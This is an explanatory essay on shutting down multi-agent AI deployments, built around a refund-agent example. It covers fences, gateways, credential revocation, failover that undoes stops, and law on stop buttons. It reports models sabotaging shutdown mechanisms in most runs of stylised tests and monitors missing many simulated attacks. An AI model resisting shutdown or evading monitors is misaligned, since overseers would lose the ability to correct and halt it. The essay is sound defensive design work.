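Workers may hold their own credentials. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three command-line coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and found that subagents inherit their parent's permissions. They also found that a task's identifier can refer to a wrapper around the working program rather than the program itself, so the program can keep running after the agent reports a successful stop.

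Messages may still be waiting in a queue after an orchestrator stops. In *Prime Agent* (2026), a background program owns the agents' sessions, so the sessions continue after the user's program disconnects. A message for an inactive agent stays available until that agent is active again. If a refund orchestrator on such a system had queued forty payments before it stopped, the payment worker could still find all forty.

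Scheduled jobs don't need an orchestrator once someone has set them up. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) warns that the usual interrupt keys don't stop a job that repeats at a fixed interval. The job keeps running for seven days unless the user asks Claude to cancel it or disables the scheduler.

Finally, an outside service may still carry out a request it accepted before the orchestrator was stopped. A bank, for example, will carry out a payment order it has accepted even if the agent that sent it no longer exists. *Richard* (2026) describes a voice assistant for long-running tasks in which ending the conversation leaves background tasks running, and cancelling a task doesn't undo changes it has made in other services.

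Prediction 4 therefore fails for any team whose workers hold their own credentials or whose work is waiting outside the orchestrator's process.

Killing the orchestrator can remove the means of stopping the workers. In *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026), the orchestrator watches for subtasks that have gone wrong, such as one stuck repeating the same error, and can have the worker's process killed. Once the orchestrator is gone, nothing else in the system decides when to kill a worker.

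Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026) propose in *When Child Inherits* that, by default, an agent in a tree may terminate another only if it has the right to terminate agents and is either the other agent's parent or the main agent at the top. In the refund team, the orchestrator is both the payment worker's parent and the main agent. Once it is stopped, no remaining agent may stop the payment worker under this rule, so the operator has to do it from outside.

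A looser rule is also risky. Cai and colleagues found that in a framework with long-lived subagents, one subagent could stop another with the same parent. A compromised worker could therefore shut down the worker that checks claims against the refund policy.

Correcting the orchestrator doesn't necessarily correct its workers either. A subagent may start with a copy of its parent's memory, and Cai and colleagues found that later changes to the original don't reach the copy. If someone gives the orchestrator the current refund policy at noon, a worker it started at eleven may still apply the old one. Cai and colleagues suggest a shared log of withdrawn instructions that each worker must check before it acts.

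Expiring credentials, which accidentally cut off some clusters in the AWS outage, can also be used to stop workers on purpose. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes an existing design in which a worker's credential stays valid only while its parent keeps proving that it is running. A worker issuing two refunds a minute could issue up to 120 more after the orchestrator dies if its credential lasts an hour, but only about one if it lasts thirty seconds. But a network fault that hides a healthy orchestrator also stops its workers, and expiry has no effect on a payment that the bank has already accepted.

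### A refund that survives a successful shutdown

Even several stops together may not be enough. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a case in which three stops all succeed and an effect still follows.

Suppose the refund team's orchestrator reserves $200 with a payment provider and queues a message telling the payment worker, on another machine, to complete the payment. The operator then tries to shut everything down. The task service acknowledges the cancellation, the operator revokes the orchestrator's access token, and the orchestrator's process ends. But the queue has already accepted the message, so the payment worker still reads it and completes the $200 payment to the customer.

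Each of the three signals was accurate. The acknowledgement meant only that the service had received the request. MCP and A2A, the standard protocols through which agents reach tools and other agents, both treat cancellation as an attempt, not proof that the work has stopped. Revoking the token blocked new uses of it, but the provider had already made the reservation and may not check the token again. The end of the process showed only that one program on one machine had stopped.

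Asking every service whether it has work left doesn't establish that all work has stopped. One service may truthfully report an empty outgoing queue just before it sends a message, and the receiving service may truthfully report an empty incoming queue just before the message arrives. Zhu and Wang use this example to show that correct local reports can lead to a false conclusion. Both of their cases are constructed, so they prove that the usual signals are not enough but don't show how often the signals mislead.

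### Withdrawing authority and fencing the action

Zhu and Wang's proposed remedy starts from the root of authority, the account or grant from which the agents' permissions derive. Each root has a numbered period of validity. Suppose the retailer's refund grant is in period 4. To shut the team down, the operator ends period 4 with an entry in a permanent ledger, after which no agent can create or extend permissions under that period. The same entry fixes the lists of services that could act for the team and messages already in transit.

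Ending the period doesn't stop the queued refund, because the payment worker had already received permission. So every service that can carry out an action must install a fence that refuses requests made under period 4. This fence blocks any request that depends on the withdrawn grant, whichever worker sends it, while the fence used after a leader election blocks orders from a replaced orchestrator.

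Some requests will arrive while the fences are going up. Each service handles these using its own record, so the services don't have to agree on the exact time. If a service accepted a payment before its fence went up, the payment remains valid and the service issues a receipt, but any later payment fails.

The operator then has to account for the messages in transit. Let T be the set of messages that agents sent under period 4 before it ended, and let B be the set for which some service has recorded a final outcome: accepted, refused at a fence, or expired. The shutdown is complete only if

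T = B

with exactly one outcome for each message. The comparison uses each message's identity because totals can mislead. If T contains three messages and the records show one outcome for the first and two for the second, the totals match but the third message is still loose. An accepted message also creates work at its destination, which needs an accounting of its own.

At the end the operator gets one of three answers, amounting to "stopped", "not stopped" and "cannot tell". The answer is "stopped" only if every service on the list has a working fence and has accounted for all its work. If any work is known to be live, such as a message still in the queue, the answer is "not stopped", even if other evidence is missing. If no work is known to be live but a service is unreachable or its records conflict, the answer is "cannot tell". Waiting does not change that answer unless new evidence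 arrives.

Even "stopped" means only that the withdrawn grant can't cause any new action at the listed services. Agents may still be running on behalf of someone else, and refunds that went out before the fences were in place stay paid.

An operator who is still investigating can take a milder measure. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) distinguishes the authority a worker has received from the part it can currently use. A system that makes this distinction could restrict the payment worker as soon as the orchestrator came under suspicion, before anyone had revoked a credential.

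### A worker that serves two principals

Deleting the orchestrator and every agent that received authority from it would be simpler, but wrong if the payment worker also serves a second principal, meaning a person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. Suppose the worker pays refunds for both the retailer and a separate online marketplace. Deleting it would stop the marketplace's legitimate refunds, but if it is left alone, it might finish the retailer's withdrawn refunds under the marketplace's permission.

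Zhu and Wang deal with this by recording which combinations of authority would be enough for each piece of work. If either the retailer's grant (A) or the marketplace's grant (B) could authorise a refund, the record is {A}, {B}. If the refund needs both, the record is {A, B}. They also record which combination the work is using now.

When the retailer withdraws A, a refund of the first kind may continue only if the system checks that B is still valid and switches the refund to B in a single step, without changing or widening what it permits. A refund that needs both can't continue. Just relabelling the work as the marketplace's doesn't count as a switch.

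*VERA* (2026), which is about withdrawing delegated permissions across organisations, also requires that an agent with another valid source of authority stay active. It adds a complication for simultaneous withdrawals. Removing either A or B alone leaves the payment worker active through the other. An operator who worked out the two cases separately and combined the results would leave the worker running, although it has no authority once both grants are gone.

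### How far the tests of these remedies go

Zhu and Wang tried their design on 17 cases. In the most useful ones, a worker process scheduled an action, acknowledged a cancellation, and then attempted the action anyway. The action went through in the two cases with cancellation alone, and in the one case where the program had withdrawn the authority but installed no fence. In the two cases with a fence as well, the program refused the action, including after a restart and when a process with out-of-date information attempted it. Since the action was the same each time, the fence explains the different outcomes.

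All 17 cases ended as the researchers had specified in advance. A separately written checker agreed with every result and rejected 44 records that the researchers had deliberately falsified. This is good evidence that the program follows its design, but weak evidence that the design works in practice, because everything ran without a network or outside service and each "payment" was an entry in a local file. Zhu and Wang also give a mathematical proof that covers far more cases, but only for systems that meet its assumptions.

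Khan tested a fence under more realistic conditions. It is a separate program that every action must pass through. It holds each action until a person approves or rejects it, records rejections, and blocks repeats and anything from a cancelled run. When Khan routed the actions from the 1,200 live runs through it, none leaked. In twenty τ-bench retail conversations, it let through all twenty legitimate changes, with a median delay of 1.1 milliseconds per change. However, Khan designed both the fence and the tests, and twenty conversations is a small sample. The check for repeats also needs a stable identifier for each action, such as the case number suggested earlier for refunds.

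Both remedies work only if every action passes through the fence, and a single forgotten tool can bypass it. If the refund team also had an older way of issuing store credit that nobody had connected to the fence, an operator could see "stopped" while credit was still going out.

Operators can make such a mistake easier to notice. Khan used Linux features to block all of a tool's network connections except the one to the fence. A forgotten tool then fails with an error the first time it tries to act, instead of succeeding unnoticed. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes another approach, in which a custodian program keeps the passwords, so the worker has none to use elsewhere. The custodian checks each request against the worker's permission and carries out the action itself.

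Both precautions require control over the systems involved. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, point out that an organisation can reach every agent when it governs the whole system, but not when its agents share an environment with those of other organisations. A retailer can put a fence in front of its own payment worker, but it can't install one inside a bank. If the bank can't refuse withdrawn requests or report which ones it has accepted, the retailer can't see whether a refund is still pending. Zhu and Wang conclude that the only sound answer in that situation is "cannot tell".

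## Which parts of an agent deployment should be built to be disabled

Killing the refund team's orchestrator can leave queued payments on their way to the bank, while a fence at the point of payment can block them. Six places where an operator could cut the team off are worth comparing: the orchestrator's process, the service that appoints its successor after a crash, the issuer of the workers' credentials, the gateway, the model endpoint and the computing hardware. The gateway is a program that every action has to pass through, so it is the natural place for a fence. The model endpoint is the address where agents send prompts and get the model's responses.

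A good stopping point has four properties: disabling it stops the system's effects, the system can't replace it without permission, an accidental stop does little harm, and only authorized people can trigger it.

| Stopping point | Does disabling it stop effects? | Can the system replace it without permission? | What does an accidental stop cost? | Who can trigger it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator process | Not work already queued or assigned | Yes, with failover | A short delay, given a good checkpoint | The operator, or anyone who can crash it |
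| Successor service | No | Often, because it runs as several copies | Nothing until the next crash | The operator |
| Credential issuer | Yes, once existing credentials expire, except for accepted work | No, if services trust only this issuer | Work stops for everyone who needs a new credential | Account administrators |
| Gateway | Yes, for later actions that pass through it | No, if agents have no other route | Actions wait, but planning continues | The operator, or the outside service that runs it |
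| Model endpoint | Only those that need a new decision | Yes, if the team can switch models | Every customer of the model loses it | The model's provider, or a government by order |
| Hardware | Only those that depend on these machines | Yes, if it has spare machines elsewhere | Everything else on the machines stops too | The data-centre operator |

### Comparing the six

The orchestrator does badly on the first two questions. *Airlock* (2026), which compares the stop controls of several toolkits, notes that agents in Microsoft's Semantic Kernel keep working after a stop if they have already received a message.

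Killing a model's process is more reliable than asking the model to stop. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an experiment in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, despite explicit instructions to allow shutdown. The scenarios were stylised, and in a benchmark of realistic, harmless tasks, resistance to shutdown was among the rarest kinds of misbehaviour, at about 16%. Perez points out that an operator can revoke a credential or cut a connection, which stops the software that carries out the model's requests, whatever the model writes.

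This makes the gateway the best main shutdown point for the refund team. Closing it holds back every later payment that goes through it, while the workers can still read messages and draft replies, so an accidental closure mostly causes delays. It can't stop payments made through a route that bypasses it.

Credentials are a good backup because services outside the team check them, and a replacement orchestrator can't issue its own. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a product that works this way, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. An operator can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. This range of choices matters because shutting down the credential issuer could lock out the staff who are trying to repair the team, while revoking the payment worker's credential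 stops only refunds.

Disabling the successor service leaves the current orchestrator running, but it prevents the appointment of a replacement once the operator shuts that orchestrator down. An election group of three nodes survives the loss of one, so the operator needs a way to suspend appointments as well as a way to shut down a node. Staff should also test the service regularly, since nobody may notice that it is down until the orchestrator crashes and nothing replaces it.

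Disabling the model endpoint affects far more people. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Perez reports that the company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages and made Fable 5 available worldwide again on 1 July, nineteen days after the order. A refund team that relied on Fable 5 would have made no new decisions in the meantime unless it could switch automatically to another company's model, though payments already in its queue could still have gone out.

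Shutting down hardware is the bluntest option. Companies can turn off individual servers, but Axios notes that very capable systems run across many computers, so no single switch shuts them down. Separate hardware can also isolate one agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites NVIDIA's statement that its Sentry design can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if the agent tries to leave its boundary.

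In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that would run only with a valid operating licence. Without one, an AI system would lose the computing power it needs. Axios reports that versions of this technology already exist, but the think tank says they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Countries with access to advanced chips would also have to coordinate so that all such chips include the mechanism.

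Licensed chips would solve part of the replacement problem, because moving a system to another data centre wouldn't keep it running if every chip there needed the same licence. They might suit a dangerous model that has escaped its owner's control, but they are much too coarse a tool for stopping a run of bad refunds. A fault in the licensing service could also cut off many unrelated users at once, and whoever controlled the licences would have great power over those users.

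### When failover undoes a stop

From outside, an orchestrator that an operator has shut down looks the same as one that has crashed. If a monitoring program starts a replacement in both cases, an operator who shuts down the orchestrator may have a new one a few seconds later, with the same queue of refunds. Failover runs without human approval, which makes it useful after a crash but also means it can reverse an operator's decision to shut the orchestrator down.

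*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a study of the software that surrounds a model, gives an example of this conflict. If a stop arrives while the program is waiting to retry or switching to a backup, the program may treat the stop as a failure and try to overcome it with retries and backups. Recovery tools can also repeat what the operator wanted to undo. According to *Airlock*, the "time travel" function in LangGraph returns a run to an earlier state and re-runs every later step, which could include a payment.

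A system could separate the two cases by how long the trouble lasts. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) compares an estimate of how far a system has drifted with a threshold over a time window. If the estimate reaches the threshold but falls below it within the window, the halt is transient, and the ordinary recovery process handles it. If the estimate stays at or above the threshold for the whole window, the halt is persistent, and the system may not clear it by changing its own baseline.

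The ban on self-clearing is sound, but the length of an outage is a poor guide to whether the operator wants a replacement. An orchestrator with a failed disk may stay down for an hour, and the retailer would want a replacement immediately. An operator who stops the team because of fraud does not want one, however short the outage has been. The system therefore needs an explicit record of the operator's decision.

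### A design that restarts after a crash but not after a withdrawal

The refund team can keep this record using the two numbers its fences already use: k, the orchestrator's term, and g, the period of the retailer's refund grant. The successor service can raise k by appointing a new orchestrator, without anyone's approval. Only named people at the retailer can close a grant period or open a new one, and no agent has a credential to change the record of those periods.

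Every payment order carries the k and g under which the orchestrator issued it. If K and G are the current values, the gateway lets an order through only if

k = K, g = G, period G is open, and nobody has yet paid this case

The successor service also checks that period G is open before it appoints anyone. Suppose the team is in period 4 and its orchestrator is in term 7:

| Event | Period | Term | Does a new orchestrator start? | What happens to payments |
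|---|---|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator crashes | 4, open | 8 | Yes | They continue under term 8 |
| A network fault hides a running orchestrator | 4, open | 8 | Yes | The gateway refuses orders from term 7 |
| The operator withdraws authority | 4, closed | 7 | No | The gateway refuses all of them |
| The orchestrator crashes after the withdrawal | 4, closed | 7 | No | The gateway still refuses all of them |
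| The retailer grants new authority | 5, open | 8 | Yes | Only orders from period 5 go through |

Ordinary failover would go wrong when the orchestrator crashes after the withdrawal. Here, even if a bug in the successor service starts a new orchestrator, the gateway rejects its orders because period 4 is closed. Opening period 5 doesn't revive the old queue either, so someone has to decide which of the waiting refunds to reissue.

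The gateway also needs a rule for what to do when it loses contact with the record of authority. If it keeps paying, a network fault or an attacker could prevent a withdrawal of authority from taking effect. If it stops immediately, every brief fault interrupts refunds. As a compromise, it could keep paying for a fixed time after it last confirmed that the period was open. With a limit of five minutes and two refunds a minute, about ten refunds could go out after a withdrawal that never reached the gateway, but faults shorter than five minutes would not interrupt refunds.

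### What happens to a half-sent refund

The effect of closing period 4 on a $200 refund depends on how far the refund has progressed. Zhu and Wang note that a system can often discard a task that an agent has only proposed, but a task close to completion may finish before the stop takes effect.

If the gateway closes before the order arrives, it refuses the order and no money moves. If the payment provider has reserved the $200 but not paid it, the gateway refuses the order that would complete the payment, and the money stays reserved until the reservation expires or someone releases it. The retailer therefore needs a separate permission that works while the gateway is closed and lets staff cancel reservations but never make payments.

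If the provider has already accepted the payment, the refund goes through and the retailer can only record it. Recovering the money from a dishonest customer is a separate process.

An order may pass the gateway just before the stop and get no reply. Staff then have to check that case number with the provider, as they would after any timeout, before they resend the order or record it as stopped.

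Blocking a payment doesn't settle the customer's claim. If the claim was valid, the retailer still owes the money, and the reply worker may already have told the customer that it is on the way.

### When an abrupt stop does more harm than a staged one

A sudden stop can be dangerous. Perez explains that in a chemical plant it can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so trained operators shut the plant down in a fixed order. Even an escalator can injure its riders if it stops without warning.

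Stopping the refund team abruptly is dangerous because it can leave a task half done. Suppose a customer swaps store credit for cash, and the payment worker cancels the credit before it sends the money. A stop between these steps leaves the customer with neither. In a staged stop, the team takes no new cases, finishes or reverses those it has begun, and then shuts down.

But a staged stop gives a faulty or compromised team more time to do harm. Suppose the team pays n refunds a minute during a wind-down of w minutes, a share f of them are wrong, and each wrong one costs c. An abrupt stop leaves m half-finished cases that cost h each to repair. The staged stop is cheaper if

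nwfc < mh

If a deployment issues two $200 refunds a minute, a three-minute staged stop lets through another $1,200 in refunds. An abrupt stop leaves five half-finished cases at $30 each, or $150 in total. The two stops therefore cost the same when 12.5% of the refunds are wrong. During a routine software update, hardly any refunds are wrong, so the staged stop is better. If half of them are fraudulent, the abrupt stop is better because the staged stop loses $600.

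Closing the gateway largely avoids this choice. It stops payments immediately but leaves the workers running, so they can still record what they have done. Killing a worker's process can destroy that record. The retailer could also set the gateway to allow the second half of an exchange already under way, though a fraudster who knew about this exception would try to exploit it.

### One stopping point or several

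With a single stopping point, everyone knows who is responsible, and the person on duty can act without finding colleagues first. Perez describes a case in which anyone could have used the stop but nobody was responsible for using it. In February 2026 a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator in Somerville, Massachusetts. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Teams of AI agents can have a similar problem. Those that Srinivasan and colleagues tested caught more sepsis cases when one agent was responsible for safety.

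Supporters of several stopping points can reply that one person could be in charge of all of them. They can also argue that a single switch gives an intruder only one target to attack. An intruder who controls it could halt refunds in the retailer's busiest week, or disable it before stealing money. The switch could also fail when the operator needs it. Perez adds that a stop at one point may leave an AI system's activity running elsewhere, and wants a legal duty to maintain the ability to stop an agentic system at each place where someone can halt it.

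Adding stop controls also makes accidental stops more likely. Suppose each control fails 5% of the time when someone needs it, and has a 10% chance each year of being triggered by mistake. With three independent controls, any of which can stop the team alone, the chance that all three fail is 0.05³, or about 0.01%. The chance of at least one accidental stop in a year rises from 10% to 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. Real controls are rarely independent. If all three use the same login system, they may fail together.

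Extra controls also give impostors more chances to misuse them. In a documented case that Perez cites, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. Every stop control therefore has to check who is using it.

The retailer can get most of both benefits by making the decision in one place and enforcing it in several. One named person owns the record of authority, and the gateway, the credential issuer and the successor service all check that record. A second person, with a separate login, can ask the payment provider to suspend the account if the record or the gateway fails. It would make sense to let either person stop the team but require both to restart it, because with refunds a mistaken stop mostly causes delay, while a mistaken restart can lose money. This rule could be wrong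 for a system that monitors hospital patients, where a stop may do more harm than a restart.

Software could trigger the stop faster than either person. OpenAI says it is working towards fully automatic shutdowns for severe problems, according to Axios, but an automatic stop works only if its monitor detects the problem. When Anthropic tested its monitoring for a report on Claude Opus 4.6, a model it has since replaced, 20 of 40 simulated attacks escaped detection in all ten trials, and the monitor caught only eight every time. An automatic stop is therefore useful alongside a person with the power to act, but a weak substitute for one.

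### Agents that belong to several organisations

The design above works because one retailer grants all the authority. Suppose its agents also deal with a courier's agent, which confirms returns, and a supplier's agent, which sends replacement goods. The three companies have no common source of authority, so nobody can stop every agent by closing one period. Each company can only withdraw the authority it granted and refuse requests at its own gateway.

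A withdrawal that follows the chain of delegation can then remove too much, as with the payment worker that also served a marketplace, or too little. *VERA* points out that a cancellation covering only one company's agents may miss an agent elsewhere whose only authority came from the withdrawn grant. If N is the whole network of delegations and e the one that somebody withdraws, the agents that should lose their authority are

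reach(N) − reach(N without e)

where "reach" means the set of agents with at least one valid chain of authority. Working this out requires information about delegations in every company involved, which some may not want to share.

Actions across company boundaries are also harder to reverse. Reid and colleagues give the example of a buyer that authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware. During a negotiation that lasts several days, the buyer realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. But the agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The buyer can't cancel the deal alone and has to go through the marketplace's dispute process.

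The example suggests that the agent should check its authority again just before it commits, and that the marketplace could hold each deal for a clearance period in which either side may intervene. A marketplace can also be a single place to stop agents that have no common root, because every deal passes through it. Reid and colleagues suggest circuit breakers, like those on stock exchanges, that pause or slow trading when many companies' agents together start to destabilise a market.

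A company may be bound by what its agent does even after it withdraws the agent's authority. Blycha and colleagues write that, under common law, a principal that has presented an agent as authorised remains bound to a third party that deals with the agent in good faith and without knowing of the withdrawal. If a supplier accepts an order from a retailer's agent five minutes after the retailer withdrew the agent's authority, the retailer may still have to pay.

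### What the law requires

The European Union has gone furthest towards a legal duty to make AI systems stoppable. *Article 14* of the AI Act, on human oversight, requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a form that allows the people overseeing them, "as appropriate and proportionate", to interrupt them with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state".

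This duty doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, sets the starting date at 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use (Annex III), and at 2 August 2028 for those that are high-risk because they are regulated products or safety components of such products (Annex I). One reason for the change was that technical standards were slow to be prepared. Systems on the market before these dates come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

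An ordinary refund team probably isn't high-risk, since Annex III covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and biometric identification. Article 14 applies to agent teams that are high-risk, but it leaves much about how to stop them unspecified. A button that stops the orchestrator while the workers keep acting would hardly halt the system. The requirement of a safe state suggests a staged stop where an abrupt one would do harm, but the article doesn't define that state. Perez also notes that it doesn't specify who may order a halt or on what evidence. Another article of the Act requires organisations that use a high-risk system to suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, but doesn't specify when they may restart it.

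The duties are weaker elsewhere. Perez examined forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven had binding requirements about stopping. None fully specified how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when to resume. South Korea provides for an emergency shutdown only when an agency requests it. No American rule written specifically for AI gives anyone the power to halt a running system, and the June order against Anthropic relied on export controls.

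### What reformers propose

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, has not become law. Perez's proposal goes beyond a kill switch. It would impose a duty to keep several stopping points in working order, give public authorities emergency power to interrupt AI at the infrastructure level, and give regulators and independent evaluators access to the evidence they need to justify a stop.

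The case for these reforms rests partly on 1,213 incidents of harm from the AI Incident Database. In about 80% of them, nothing stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible but didn't happen, what was missing was mostly legal authority for informational, economic and social harms, and mostly the technical means for physical harms and agentic systems. The percentage is a rough guide, because two language models classified the incidents and a public database can't represent all uses of AI.

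In November 2026 Blycha and colleagues proposed a "legal kill switch". Each agent would be listed on a public register and tied to an identified person or company and to a contract that software can read. The system would revoke the orchestrator's authority, and every credential derived from it, if the agent broke a term of that contract or its principal ordered the revocation, so the workers would need no separate order to stop. Other companies' software would refuse requests made with a revoked credential, and a log would record when the authority ended and when the agent actually stopped.

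This would put the stop at the credentials and at other companies' gateways, where it doesn't depend on the orchestrator. It would also shorten the time in which a supplier could rely on withdrawn authority:

longest exposure = the shorter of the time for notice to arrive and the time until the credential expires

If a credential has an hour left and notice reaches the supplier in five seconds, the exposure lasts five seconds, but it could last up to an hour if the supplier's system is offline and misses the notice. Contracts could state that this message counts as legal notice, but binding companies outside those contracts would take legislation.

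Contracts may also slow the switch down, because the proposal allows for notice periods and time to fix a breach before revocation takes effect. With a 24-hour notice period, a compromised refund team could keep paying for another day unless the contract also let the retailer narrow the team's powers immediately. Blycha and colleagues provide for narrowing an agent's powers where a full stop would cause serious losses. They also acknowledge that registration can't prevent someone from copying an openly available model onto outside hardware. Participating companies would refuse to deal with such a copy because it would have no valid credential, but it could still act wherever nobody checks credentials.
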